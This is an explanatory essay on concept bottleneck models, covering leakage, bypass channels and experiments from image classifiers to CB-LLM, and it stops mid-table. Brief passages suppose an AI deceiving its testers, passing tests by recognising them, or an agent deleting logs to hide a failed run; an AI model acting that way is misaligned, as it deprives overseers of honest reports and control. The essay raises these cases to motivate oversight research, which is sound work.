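# Whether concept bottleneck designs could make frontier AI systems legible

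## What a concept bottleneck is and what legibility would require

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of quantities with human-readable names, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those quantities alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. In one of the paper's applications, a model estimates features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and grades the arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist who doubts the grade can check the estimates, correct any that are wrong, and see whether the grade changes.

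Researchers were already recognising faces and animals through named attributes in 2009, before the term "concept bottleneck" existed, but neural networks that went straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. By 2018 researchers were using the design again, now with deep networks, for particular tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease, and papers on it have multiplied since 2020. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred works on the design, most of them about classifying images. It was applied to language models later. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) identifies Steerling-8B, the subject of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), as the largest public language model with interpretability built in.

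Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small compared with the most capable systems. It is an open question whether a concept layer, or something else in the same role, could make those systems legible. A system is legible if a competent reader can tell from its readable part what a decision rested on, and the hard part is making sure the reader is right.

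### A loan decision with three concepts

In symbols, a function g maps the input x to a list of concept values, and a function f maps those values to the prediction, f(g(x)). The input affects the prediction only through the concept values. Usually g is a large neural network and f is something simple, often a weighted sum.

Suppose a lender receives an application form, a year of bank statements and a credit file. The function g turns these into three numbers between 0 and 1, one each for steady income, heavy debt and missed payments. The function f then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the lender approves any application whose total is above zero.

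| Concept | Value from g | Weight in f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.9 | +3 | +2.7 |
| Heavy debt | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | 0.6 | −4 | −2.4 |
| Score | | | −0.5 |

The lender refuses this application because missed payments offset most of the credit for steady income, as the last column shows. Suppose a loan officer finds that the missed payment was a clerical error at the bank. She sets that value to 0, the score rises to +1.9, and the application passes. Koh and colleagues call such an edit an intervention. They caution that it shows how the model would have decided but is not evidence about causes in the world. In their example, swelling could help a model grade arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

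The values in the table are soft concepts, which f receives as graded numbers. A model with hard concepts would first round each value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). For this applicant, f would then receive 1, 0 and 1 and give a score of −1.

### Leakage, incompleteness and bypass

Leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose the lender trained g and f together to predict defaults, and defaults are more common in one district. Two applicants have each missed a payment, and g gives both of them 1.0 for steady income and 0.2 for heavy debt. For missed payments, g gives the first applicant 0.6 and the second, who lives in that district, 0.7. Both values are above 0.5, so both count as correct when concept accuracy is measured. But the first applicant scores +0.2 and gets the loan, while the second scores −0.2 and is refused. A loan officer who reads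 the second file will attribute the refusal to the missed payment and won't see that the district affected it. Hard concepts would remove this particular difference, but both applicants would then be refused.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each variable in the bottleneck to hold enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from holding other information too. In the worst case, they observe, a single variable could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

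A set of concepts is incomplete when it lacks information the task needs. The lender's model has no concept for a guarantor, so f scores an applicant with a wealthy co-signer the same as an otherwise identical applicant without one. A complete set would satisfy I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y. Real concept sets seldom meet that condition. Incompleteness also encourages leakage, as Knab and colleagues explain, because a model can encode the missing information in the values of the concepts it does have.

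A bypass is any route from input to output that does not run through named concepts. Designers often add one to recover accuracy that an incomplete concept set would lose. In the loan model, it would be a fourth, unnamed term in the sum. In an additive model like this, the residual is whatever remains after subtracting every concept's contribution. A bypass can also undermine the officer's correction, because traces of the supposed missed payment may still reach the score through it.

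A model can have a large bypass and hardly any leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four architectures, one of which scored near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore means little until someone has checked that the model's predictions depend on its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, which makes a model that leaks nothing less accurate. He would keep some leakage, provided that training also makes the model perform well when people supply the correct concept values. He adds that a leak-free model with incomplete concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. That seems too strong for the loan example. A strict model that refuses the applicant with the co-signing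 aunt has made a poor decision, but the three contributions account for it exactly. He is more convincing about incentives, since few lenders would keep a model that turned away good customers just to have a tidy explanation. Leakage seems harder to accept in a safety measure, because an overseer may need to see exactly the information that the named concepts leave out.

### Why a developer or regulator would want a readable layer

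*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, gives mortgage assessment as a case where decisions must legally be explainable, which rules out opaque models. For systems that write code and act as agents, running commands and changing files with little supervision, the argument for legibility is that testing can miss problems. A program may pass every test by recognising the tests rather than solving the problem. Amodei makes a similar point about deception. Outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to mislead the tester, and he compares relying on it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. With a readable layer, a developer could look for a bad reason before the model acts on it, and a regulator could ask for evidence beyond a list of passed tests. Amodei would not yet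 require companies to inspect their models' internals, because it is unclear what such a law should ask for, but he would have them disclose how they use interpretability in testing before release.

His hopes also rest on a different technique, post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining a finished model that was trained without regard to explanation. He wants something like a brain scan for such models. A researcher might train a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect "missed payments" in the model's internal activity, or fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses that activity as a few active features out of millions. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these methods from built-in designs by whether the model computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing them changes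 the output. A probe is not part of that computation, so it may detect information that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activity, and the explanation inherits the error.

A feature found after training can also steer the output, so the boundary is less clear in practice. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of their models, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A strict bottleneck also guarantees that no information reaches the output by another route. The loan officer who has read the three values has read everything that f received, whereas a researcher with a list of discovered features does not know what the list is missing. A bottleneck with a bypass loses that guarantee, but Gao and colleagues still count it as a built-in design, one that gives up some of the match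 between explanation and computation in exchange for capability.

### Topics, attitudes and reasons

Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file, and a reader can see that the topics active inside the agent at that moment were logs, deletion and disk space. This list is equally consistent with an agent making room on a full disk and one hiding a failed run. To tell them apart, the reader would need to know what the agent takes to be true (for example, that the logs are out of date) and what it is trying to bring about. Even that might not be enough, because an agent could have both goals and act on only one of them, so the reader would also have to find out which goal led to the deletion.

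Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, provides terms for distinguishing the topics a system represents from its beliefs and goals. Concepts such as *human* or *loan* are not true or false on their own, but they combine into propositions, which can be. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, or giving it a probability of one in four. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the proposition doesn't reveal the system's attitude towards it. In one of Chalmers's examples, a system might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it might have that outcome as a goal. The concepts and the proposition are the same in both cases, but only a system with the goal would be working to keep the group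 from getting loans.

Chalmers, a philosopher, proposes that the field aim for what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. His toy log for a chess program lists a goal (winning the game), a judgement with a credence of 0.8 (that a certain queen move will win), a second goal (making that move) and then the move itself. Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce, and a reviewer of the deleted log file would want those links most. He says that no broad and reliable technique for this exists yet.

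Here, "belief" and "goal" are meant only in a thin sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Chalmers uses this sense to avoid the objection that software has no beliefs or desires. A harder problem is that theories that assign attitudes to a system based on how it uses its internal states often allow several interpretations. Some entries in a thought log might therefore reflect the interpreter's choices as much as the system's states.

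The distinction is hard to see in the loan model because every slot concerns one subject, the applicant, and one attitude, a judgement that the concept applies. "Missed payments, 0.6" reads as a degree of belief in a proposition, and the weights in f supply the reasons. In a language model, neither the subject nor the attitude is fixed. A slot named "fraud" could be active while the model writes software to detect fraud, summarises a fraud trial, or commits fraud. A readable layer that works for a classifier may therefore be far from sufficient for an agent, even if every slot is named accurately. Chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, is at least in sentences, though Chalmers warns that it often reflects the process behind the answer inaccurately.

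### Five tests for a readable layer

Researchers usually judge these models on three measures, which Espinosa Zarlenga lists as task fidelity (are the answers right?), concept fidelity (are the concept values right?) and intervenability (do the answers improve as people supply correct concept values?). These measures suit a bird classifier, but they do not cover what people can do with the concept layer or how much computation happens before it. Assessing the cases from image classifiers to frontier models requires five tests.

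1. Cost. How much accuracy, computing power or time did the readable layer take? The fair comparison is with an opaque model of similar size and training, and the bill should include the work of labelling concepts.
2. Share of the decision. How much of the output came through named concepts? For the strict loan model the answer is all of it. Add an unnamed term worth +0.8 and the refusal in the table becomes an approval, although none of the three concepts has moved.
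3. Truth of the names. Does each variable track what its name describes, and nothing else? Concept accuracy alone cannot settle this, as the applicants with 0.6 and 0.7 showed. The answer may also change with further training.
4. Use to human readers. Can people predict the model's behaviour or catch its mistakes with the layer's help? Evidence is thin. Knab and colleagues found few user studies, and those often ask whether the concept names mean something to people, which is easier to establish than whether anyone can debug a model with them. Three concepts also make lighter reading than several thousand.
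5. Computation outside the layer. How much of the work happens where nobody can read it? The lender's f has three weights, while g might have billions of parameters.

The share of the decision that bypasses the layer is easily confused with the amount of computation done outside it. A strict bottleneck passes its whole decision through named concepts by construction, but nearly all of its computation can still be hidden inside g. That may be tolerable for a loan, since an officer can check "missed payments" against the credit file. For an agent's plan, there is no such file to check. If the planning happens inside g, the layer shows the plan's conclusion but none of the steps that led to it.

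## Bird and knee X-ray classifiers: what the first bottlenecks cost and leaked

Koh and colleagues tried the strict design on two tasks where a person can check the concepts against the input. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model had to use ten graded concepts to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a scale of arthritis severity that the researchers reduced to four levels. The second used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. In both tasks, g was a large image network. f was a small network for knees and a single weighted sum per species for birds.

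They trained each model in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels, and the two are combined only after training. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs, so f can adapt to patterns in those outputs. Joint training adjusts both to minimise the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, so a small λ puts most of the weight on the answer. The control was the same network trained without concept labels.

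| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error (grades run 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, the readable layer did not increase error, and the sequential model matched the control with about a quarter of the training images. These results are less surprising given that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. For birds, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the control's, and the other two models' rates were more than 6 points higher.

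The 2.4 points understate how much accuracy is lost in making a bird model that people can correct. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the independent and sequential bird models improved, but the joint model did not. Part of the reason was that its f received raw scores, which have no natural value for "yes", so the researchers had to pick a high or low value from the training data. When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error rose to 22.4%, so a joint model that responded properly to correction lost about 5 points of accuracy. Among the knee models, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, except in a joint model with λ at 0.01, where supplying all the true values made the grades slightly worse.

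The bottleneck also reduced errors when the birds' backgrounds changed, a benefit the table leaves out. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The control then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Concepts such as wing colour occur in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which made the bottleneck less likely to rely on the background.

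The bird labels do not always match what is visible in the photograph. Individual annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", including one photographed with its wings out of view. A network can therefore score well on concepts without detecting them, by recognising the species and reproducing its labels, although the design is supposed to infer the species from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga recounts that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and found that accurate concept predictions did not always rely on the relevant part of the image.

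### Predicting odd and even from absent digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case of this problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a standard set of handwritten digits, then trained a model with two soft concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every remaining image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first model's outputs for those two concepts. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

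Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the model sequentially, so g had never seen the odd-or-even labels and was not trained to pass on information about them. But the probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far it lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so digits that look a little like a 4 get slightly higher values than those that don't. The second network learned which of these faint resemblances go with even digits. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that soft concepts unavoidably carry some information about the layout of the data along with the concept.

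Joint training adds an incentive for leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. If g rates fur slightly above tail for cats and the reverse for dogs, f can separate the two animals perfectly while both concepts stay correct. They also repeated the bird experiment with a stricter measure of concept accuracy, counting a photograph only if all 112 concepts were right. The sequential model got every concept right on 46.1% of photographs and the species right on 73.9%. With λ at 0.1, the joint model got every concept right on 47.9%, only 1.8 points more, but the species right on 82.7%, 8.8 points more.

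With λ at 0.01, the joint model got every concept right on only 0.1% of photographs but named the species correctly on 82.1%. Its average concept error could still have been low. Koh and colleagues reported an average concept error of 3.1% for their own joint model, or about 3.5 mistakes per bird across 112 concepts. A few mistakes on nearly every bird are also what one would expect if the model were using some concepts as a code for the species. The effect of correcting the concepts supports this reading. As Havasi and colleagues supplied true concept values, the accuracy of the sequential and joint models fell, because each correction erased part of the information f relied on.

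### How many bits ten concepts can carry

A rough calculation shows how much more information soft concepts can carry than hard ones. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten hard concepts, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, carry at most 10 bits. If the concepts are soft and f can distinguish 100 levels of each, there are 100¹⁰ patterns, and the limit is 10 × log₂ 100, or about 66 bits.

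An ordinary accuracy check would not detect most of the extra capacity. If every value must stay on the correct side of 0.5, each slot can still pass f any of 50 levels, so ten slots can carry 10 × log₂ 50, or about 56 bits. A model could use all 56 bits without changing any rounded concept. Identifying one species out of 200 takes only log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so two soft concepts (2,500 combinations) would be enough.

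These are limits on how much information could pass, and a trained model may use little of that capacity. They also depend on how the designer encodes a concept. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) turns the ten knee concepts into 40 binary ones, or about four levels each, which would allow 20 bits even without soft values. The grade has four levels, so it needs at most 2 bits.

Ten hard yes-or-no concepts can also encode the species, since they have 1,024 possible patterns and there are only 200 species. But g would have to report some concepts falsely to do this, and a check against the labels could catch that. Hard concepts therefore seem much safer, and Havasi and colleagues describe them as resilient to leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because of an experiment with meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined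 each concept by which side of a plane an image falls on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels reached 99%. In this experiment the soft version leaked more than the hard one at every size, although *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that hard concepts leak considerably more than soft ones.

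Whether the hard column shows leakage depends on how leakage is defined. Each hard value records only which side of a plane the image is on, which is all that its name means. The result is still easy to misinterpret, because ten concepts unrelated to whether a number is odd or even predicted it correctly 73% of the time. Good predictions from named concepts are therefore weak evidence that those concepts are good reasons for the answer.

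Havasi and colleagues guard against leakage through training as well as binary values. They train f on true concept labels and g only to predict those labels, so training rewards neither for using a private code. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that this lowers accuracy because no information passes between the two parts during training. On birds, the plain hard model got 79.5% of species right. Havasi and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having g predict the concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions, so that predicting "fur" can rule out "scales". That version got 81.7% of species right, compared with 82.5% for Koh and colleagues' unconstrained network, and it got all 112 concepts right on 81.4% of photographs.

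This is probably the best result for strict bottlenecks in the early work, but the hard sequential predictor took about five times as long to train as the soft models. It needed 200 passes through the data at 83 seconds each, compared with 60 passes at 53 seconds each.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores, one for information about the answer and one for information about other concepts. Both use mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits that knowing A gives about B. Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it, and Y is the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the two conditions as follows.

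- Concepts-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The model's version of the concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.
- Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The model's version of one concept reveals more about another concept than the true value would.

The subtraction matters because true concepts also carry information about the answer, as the designer intends. In the experiment with the absent digits, the true concepts never vary, so they carry 0 bits about whether a digit is odd or even. A predictor that is right 69% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question must be receiving at least 0.11 bits, all of which is concepts-task leakage here. Interconcept leakage would occur if a slot for fur also indicated whether the animal had claws, beyond what fur itself suggests.

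Parisini and colleagues report that their scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. A developer could therefore learn in advance that corrections are likely to fail, which is more useful than knowing only whether the concepts are pure. Parisini and colleagues also applied the scores to concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. These models allow concepts-task leakage by design, and they found interconcept leakage in them too. The capacity calculation suggests why longer representations are harder to keep free of leakage. With 16 numbers per concept and 100 readable levels per number, ten concepts could carry more than 1,000 bits.

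They base their design guidelines on an analysis of the causes, and they think a careful designer can reduce leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that it may always be a problem when g is an opaque network. A developer who followed good guidelines would still need to verify the result, and the scores are only estimates. As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, nobody can compute these quantities exactly when the representation is continuous and has many dimensions. A low score for a large model might mean that there is little leakage, or that the estimator failed to find a code.

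### Lost, leaked or bypassed

When the concepts lack information that the answer needs, the model can do without it and lose accuracy, leak it through the concepts it has, or send it through a bypass. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial dataset that shows all three outcomes. Each example has three independent numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The designer knows about the first two numbers and has no concept for the third.

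A network that received only the true signs of the first two numbers was right 75% of the time, because those signs determine the answer when they agree and leave the network guessing when they differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with two soft concepts was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its slots also predicted the missing third sign, with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The researchers then added an unnamed third slot as a bypass, hoping it would capture the missing concept. It did so in only some runs, and most of the leak into the two named slots remained.

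The first two outcomes also occur with real images. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on fewer and fewer concepts, the types of model that restrict leakage lost the most accuracy.

Havasi and colleagues had more success with a bypass, which they call a side channel. They added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts to the bird model and trained the named ones only to match their labels. When the set of named concepts was incomplete, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the leaky joint model. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel could undermine corrections, but corrections still worked in these experiments. Corrections were weaker when the model had only one or two groups of named bird concepts, but caught up as the number of groups grew.

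A side channel has another advantage over leakage, in that someone can switch it off. Havasi and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate what the unnamed concepts would typically be, given the named ones. Using that estimate in place of the real side channel yields a prediction that depends on the named concepts alone, and comparing the two predictions leads to a completeness score:

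C = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The C inside the brackets is the set of named concepts, and X is the input. A score of 0.6 would mean that the named concepts contain 60% of the information about the answer that the concepts and the input contain combined.

Havasi and colleagues also use the score to judge how heavily a model relies on its side channel, but it could mislead there. If "black wings" is available both as a named concept and in an unnamed slot, the formula attributes the information to the named concept even when f uses the unnamed slot. The score measures how much the named concepts could explain, but an overseer would also want to know how much they did explain in a particular decision. The same question arises with the residual in Steerling-8B.

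Of the three outcomes, the bypass seems the least bad for a safety measure, because an overseer knows where it is and can measure it. Leaked information is harder to deal with because it sits under the name of a different concept. Losing the information hides nothing from the overseer but, as with the lender, is a poor commercial choice.

### Whether a larger vocabulary helps

The obvious response to leakage is to name more concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes a similar proposal by Sawada and Nakamura, who blame leakage on a bottleneck too small for what an image contains and enlarge it with unnamed concepts. Adding concepts has some merit when the task is fixed. As Havasi and colleagues added groups of bird concepts, completeness rose and reached 1 before they had used them all. From that point, the named concepts captured all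 the information the image contained about the species.

But models leaked even when their concept sets were complete. Havasi and colleagues estimated that both of their datasets had complete concept sets in the main comparison, which included the model that got all its bird concepts right on only 0.1% of photographs. The leakage there came from using a predictor that handled each concept separately and could not express how concepts go together. In a smaller test by Mahinpei and colleagues, on an artificial dataset with all three concepts named, each slot still carried some information about the other two concepts.

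Adding concepts also increases the capacity for leakage. In the experiment with random planes, going from 1 concept to 100 widened the gap between soft and hard accuracy from 3 points to 14. With 100 readable levels each, 10,000 soft concepts could carry about 66,000 bits. But a fuller vocabulary also reduces the incentive for leakage because less information is missing, though stronger training pressure may create new incentives. None of these experiments shows which effect dominates in a large system.

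Whether a list of concepts is complete also depends on the question. The 112 bird concepts may be enough to tell 200 species apart, but they would be of little use for judging whether a bird is ill. A system that answers whatever people ask would need concepts for questions nobody had thought of when the list was drawn up. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly notes that people designing labelled datasets can't foresee every concept a later task will need. Having a language model propose the concepts makes a long list easier to produce, but he notes that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than opaque networks, which implies that their lists leave something out.

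Concept errors also make these models harder to check. The independent and sequential bird models got an average of 3.4% of concepts wrong, or almost four of the 112 for each photograph. Havasi and colleagues' figures suggest that these errors cluster, with none for about half the birds and perhaps seven each for the rest. At the same rate, a list of 10,000 concepts would contain about 340 errors for every input. Most might not affect the answer, but a reader would have to work out which ones did.

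## CB-LLM: adding a concept layer to an existing language model

Developers can train a new language model around a concept layer or add the layer to an existing model. Adding it takes much less compute because it avoids repeating pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for doing this, called CB-LLM. One version sorts texts into categories and passes every decision through named concepts. The other version writes text and needs a bypass, a path that lets some information reach the output without going through the named concepts.

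### Sorting texts with a few hundred concepts

The main classification experiments start from RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained model for reading text. For Yelp reviews, which the model must label positive or negative, the method has five steps.

1. ChatGPT lists features typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares every review with every concept. The score for concept c and review x is the dot product E(c) · E(x).
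3. A correction step sets negative scores to zero, along with every score for a concept that ChatGPT listed under the wrong class for that review.
4. RoBERTa and a new concept layer train together to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A weighted sum learns to predict the class from the concept layer's positive outputs, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

The second step makes the method practical. DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries, has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so asking a language model about each pair of text and concept would take about 267 million queries. The embedding model scored all the pairs in 1.7 hours. Training then took about nine hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on one task).

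| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 4 | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, adding the concept layer reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but the correction uses the true class label. If a diner leaves a positive review but complains about the price, the training target for "overpriced" is zero. Training therefore rewards the layer for predicting the class first and then activating the concepts that belong to it, much as the bird classifiers could recognise a species and reproduce its labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) traces leakage in an image model to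 concept labels that similarly depended on the class.

Sun and colleagues see the correction as a way to fix bad embedding scores, and that probably explains some of the gain. For example, a review saying that a meal was *not* overpriced may still score as similar to "overpriced". But the concept labels depend on the text alone only in the uncorrected column, where the model loses 4.5 to 5 points on three of the four datasets.

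The trained layer kept some independence from the class. One review praised the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified it as negative. When the researchers deleted the "overpriced" neuron, the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the prediction became positive. Across the Yelp test set, the same deletion changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews (79%) did complain about overpricing. In the other 564, the neuron had determined the prediction although the judging model found no clear complaint about overpricing. Some of these will be the judging model's mistakes, but others may reflect leakage.

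Crowd workers rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that most activated its neuron, and gave CB-LLM an average of 4.12 out of 5. A rebuilt version of two earlier methods got 2.75, though it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. A name can match the texts well and still be misleading about what the neuron detects. The top texts for "clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint about a film whose jokes depend on knees to the crotch, so the neuron seems to respond to talk of comedy, including bad comedy. Workers also compared explanations from the two systems and more often preferred CB-LLM's. They were not asked in either task to predict the model's decisions or find its errors.

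### Writing text beside unnamed neurons

A model that writes must score every word in its vocabulary at every step, and Sun and colleagues accept that no concept layer can hold everything this requires. They therefore place a second layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer, which is why Gao and colleagues class CB-LLM as a hybrid bottleneck. The score of a word v is

score(v) = Σᵢ Wᵥᵢ aᵢ + Σⱼ Uᵥⱼ zⱼ + bᵥ

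where the aᵢ are the named concepts, the zⱼ are the unnamed neurons, W and U are learned weights, and bᵥ is a constant.

The base model was Llama3-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used the datasets' own class labels as concepts, which gave two for each set of reviews, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia, compared with hundreds in the classifier.

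Because the bypass is so wide, training could leave the named neurons with no influence on the words. Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training, in which a small linear classifier learns to predict the topic from the unnamed neurons while those neurons learn to make its output uniform. For AG News, success would mean that the classifier assigns each of the four topics a probability of 25%. The classifier can detect only what a weighted sum can extract, but this limitation matters less because the word scores are also weighted sums.

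The researchers measured three things: detection, steering and perplexity. Detection is how often the most active concept neuron matches the text's label. To test steering, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) without a prompt, and used another classifier to judge whether the text fitted the concept. Perplexity is how poorly the original Llama3-8B predicts the generated text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

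| Dataset | Detection: CB-LLM / ordinary Llama3 | Steering: with / without adversarial training | Steering by chance | Perplexity: CB-LLM / ordinary Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.4% / 96.9% | 82% / 57% | 50% | 116.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp | 98.6% / 98.5% | 95% / 69% | 50% | 13.0 / 6.6 |
| AG News | 94.4% / 94.9% | 85% / 52% | 25% | 18.3 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.2% / 99.2% | 76% / 21% | 7% | 37.6 / 41.5 |

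Detection is as good as in an ordinary model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the adversarial training clearly helps steering. The text quality result is weaker than the researchers suggest. They call the perplexities similar because text that lacks fluency can reach about 500. But perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp, and counting repeat experiments with two other base models, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, it was higher than the ordinary model's in 10 of 12 comparisons. The three measures also wouldn't detect a loss of other abilities, since none of them requires the model to answer a question, follow an argument or write a program.

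### How much of a word choice four topics can explain

Sun and colleagues do not report how much of each word's score comes from the unnamed neurons, although anyone with the model could compute it from the formula. A rough calculation suggests that these neurons explain a very large share of the writing. A perplexity of 18.25 on AG News corresponds to log₂ 18.25, or about 4.2 bits per token, so a 100-token sample contains roughly 420 bits. Choosing one of four topics takes 2 bits. The topic makes some words more likely throughout the text, but almost everything that distinguishes one sports report from another must come from something else. The named neurons could supply more than 2 bits because their values can change at every token, but anything they supplied beyond the topic would be leakage.

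Steering doesn't show how much the named neurons normally contribute. Setting a neuron to 100 shows that it can pull the text towards sport, but it may do little at ordinary values. The training objective doesn't encourage the model to rely on the named neurons either, because it penalizes large weights for the named concepts but not for the unnamed neurons. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Steerling-8B's training randomly blanks parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

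For open-ended work, the problem is that the concept list leaves things out. Suppose the coding agent that deleted a log file had AG News's four concepts. Its technology neuron would probably be active whether it was freeing disk space or hiding a failed run, and the difference would lie in the unnamed neurons. The adversarial training would not reveal that difference, because it removes only information about concepts on the list. A longer list would cover more, but the training would then remove more of the information in the unnamed neurons that the model uses to write. The experiments used two to 14 concepts, so they don't show whether the model could still write fluently with a thousand.

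A chatbot built on the same design is closer to a safety application. It has four concept neurons, two that detect whether a request is benign or harmful and two that control whether the reply is benign or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and steering its replies worked 91% of the time. However, anyone with access to the steering can also use it to get toxic replies. A reader can see that the model has classed a request as harmful, but not how it arrived at the content of its answer.

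### Concept summaries at several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) changes both where the concepts sit and where their names come from. It attaches a small module to each of several layers of a pretrained model. The module turns the layer's state at each word into a few dozen concept values, multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average over the words in the text. The final predictor receives only these averages, so it has no unnamed side channel. The model's ordinary layers still pass their full states to one another, so the concepts do not constrain that computation.

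The concepts form during training, with penalties for activating many concepts and for overlap between them. They are named only after training, when two language models propose names based on the texts that activate each concept and a third chooses between them.

| Task | Base model | Measure | Ordinary model | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | RoBERTa-base | F1, averaged over emotions | 52.3 | 45.9 |
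| Four news topics | RoBERTa-base | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Toxic comments | ModernBERT-base | F1 on the main label | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Missing verb | Qwen2-7B | First guess correct | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Missing verb | Qwen2-7B | Correct word in top ten | 86.8% | 80.9% |

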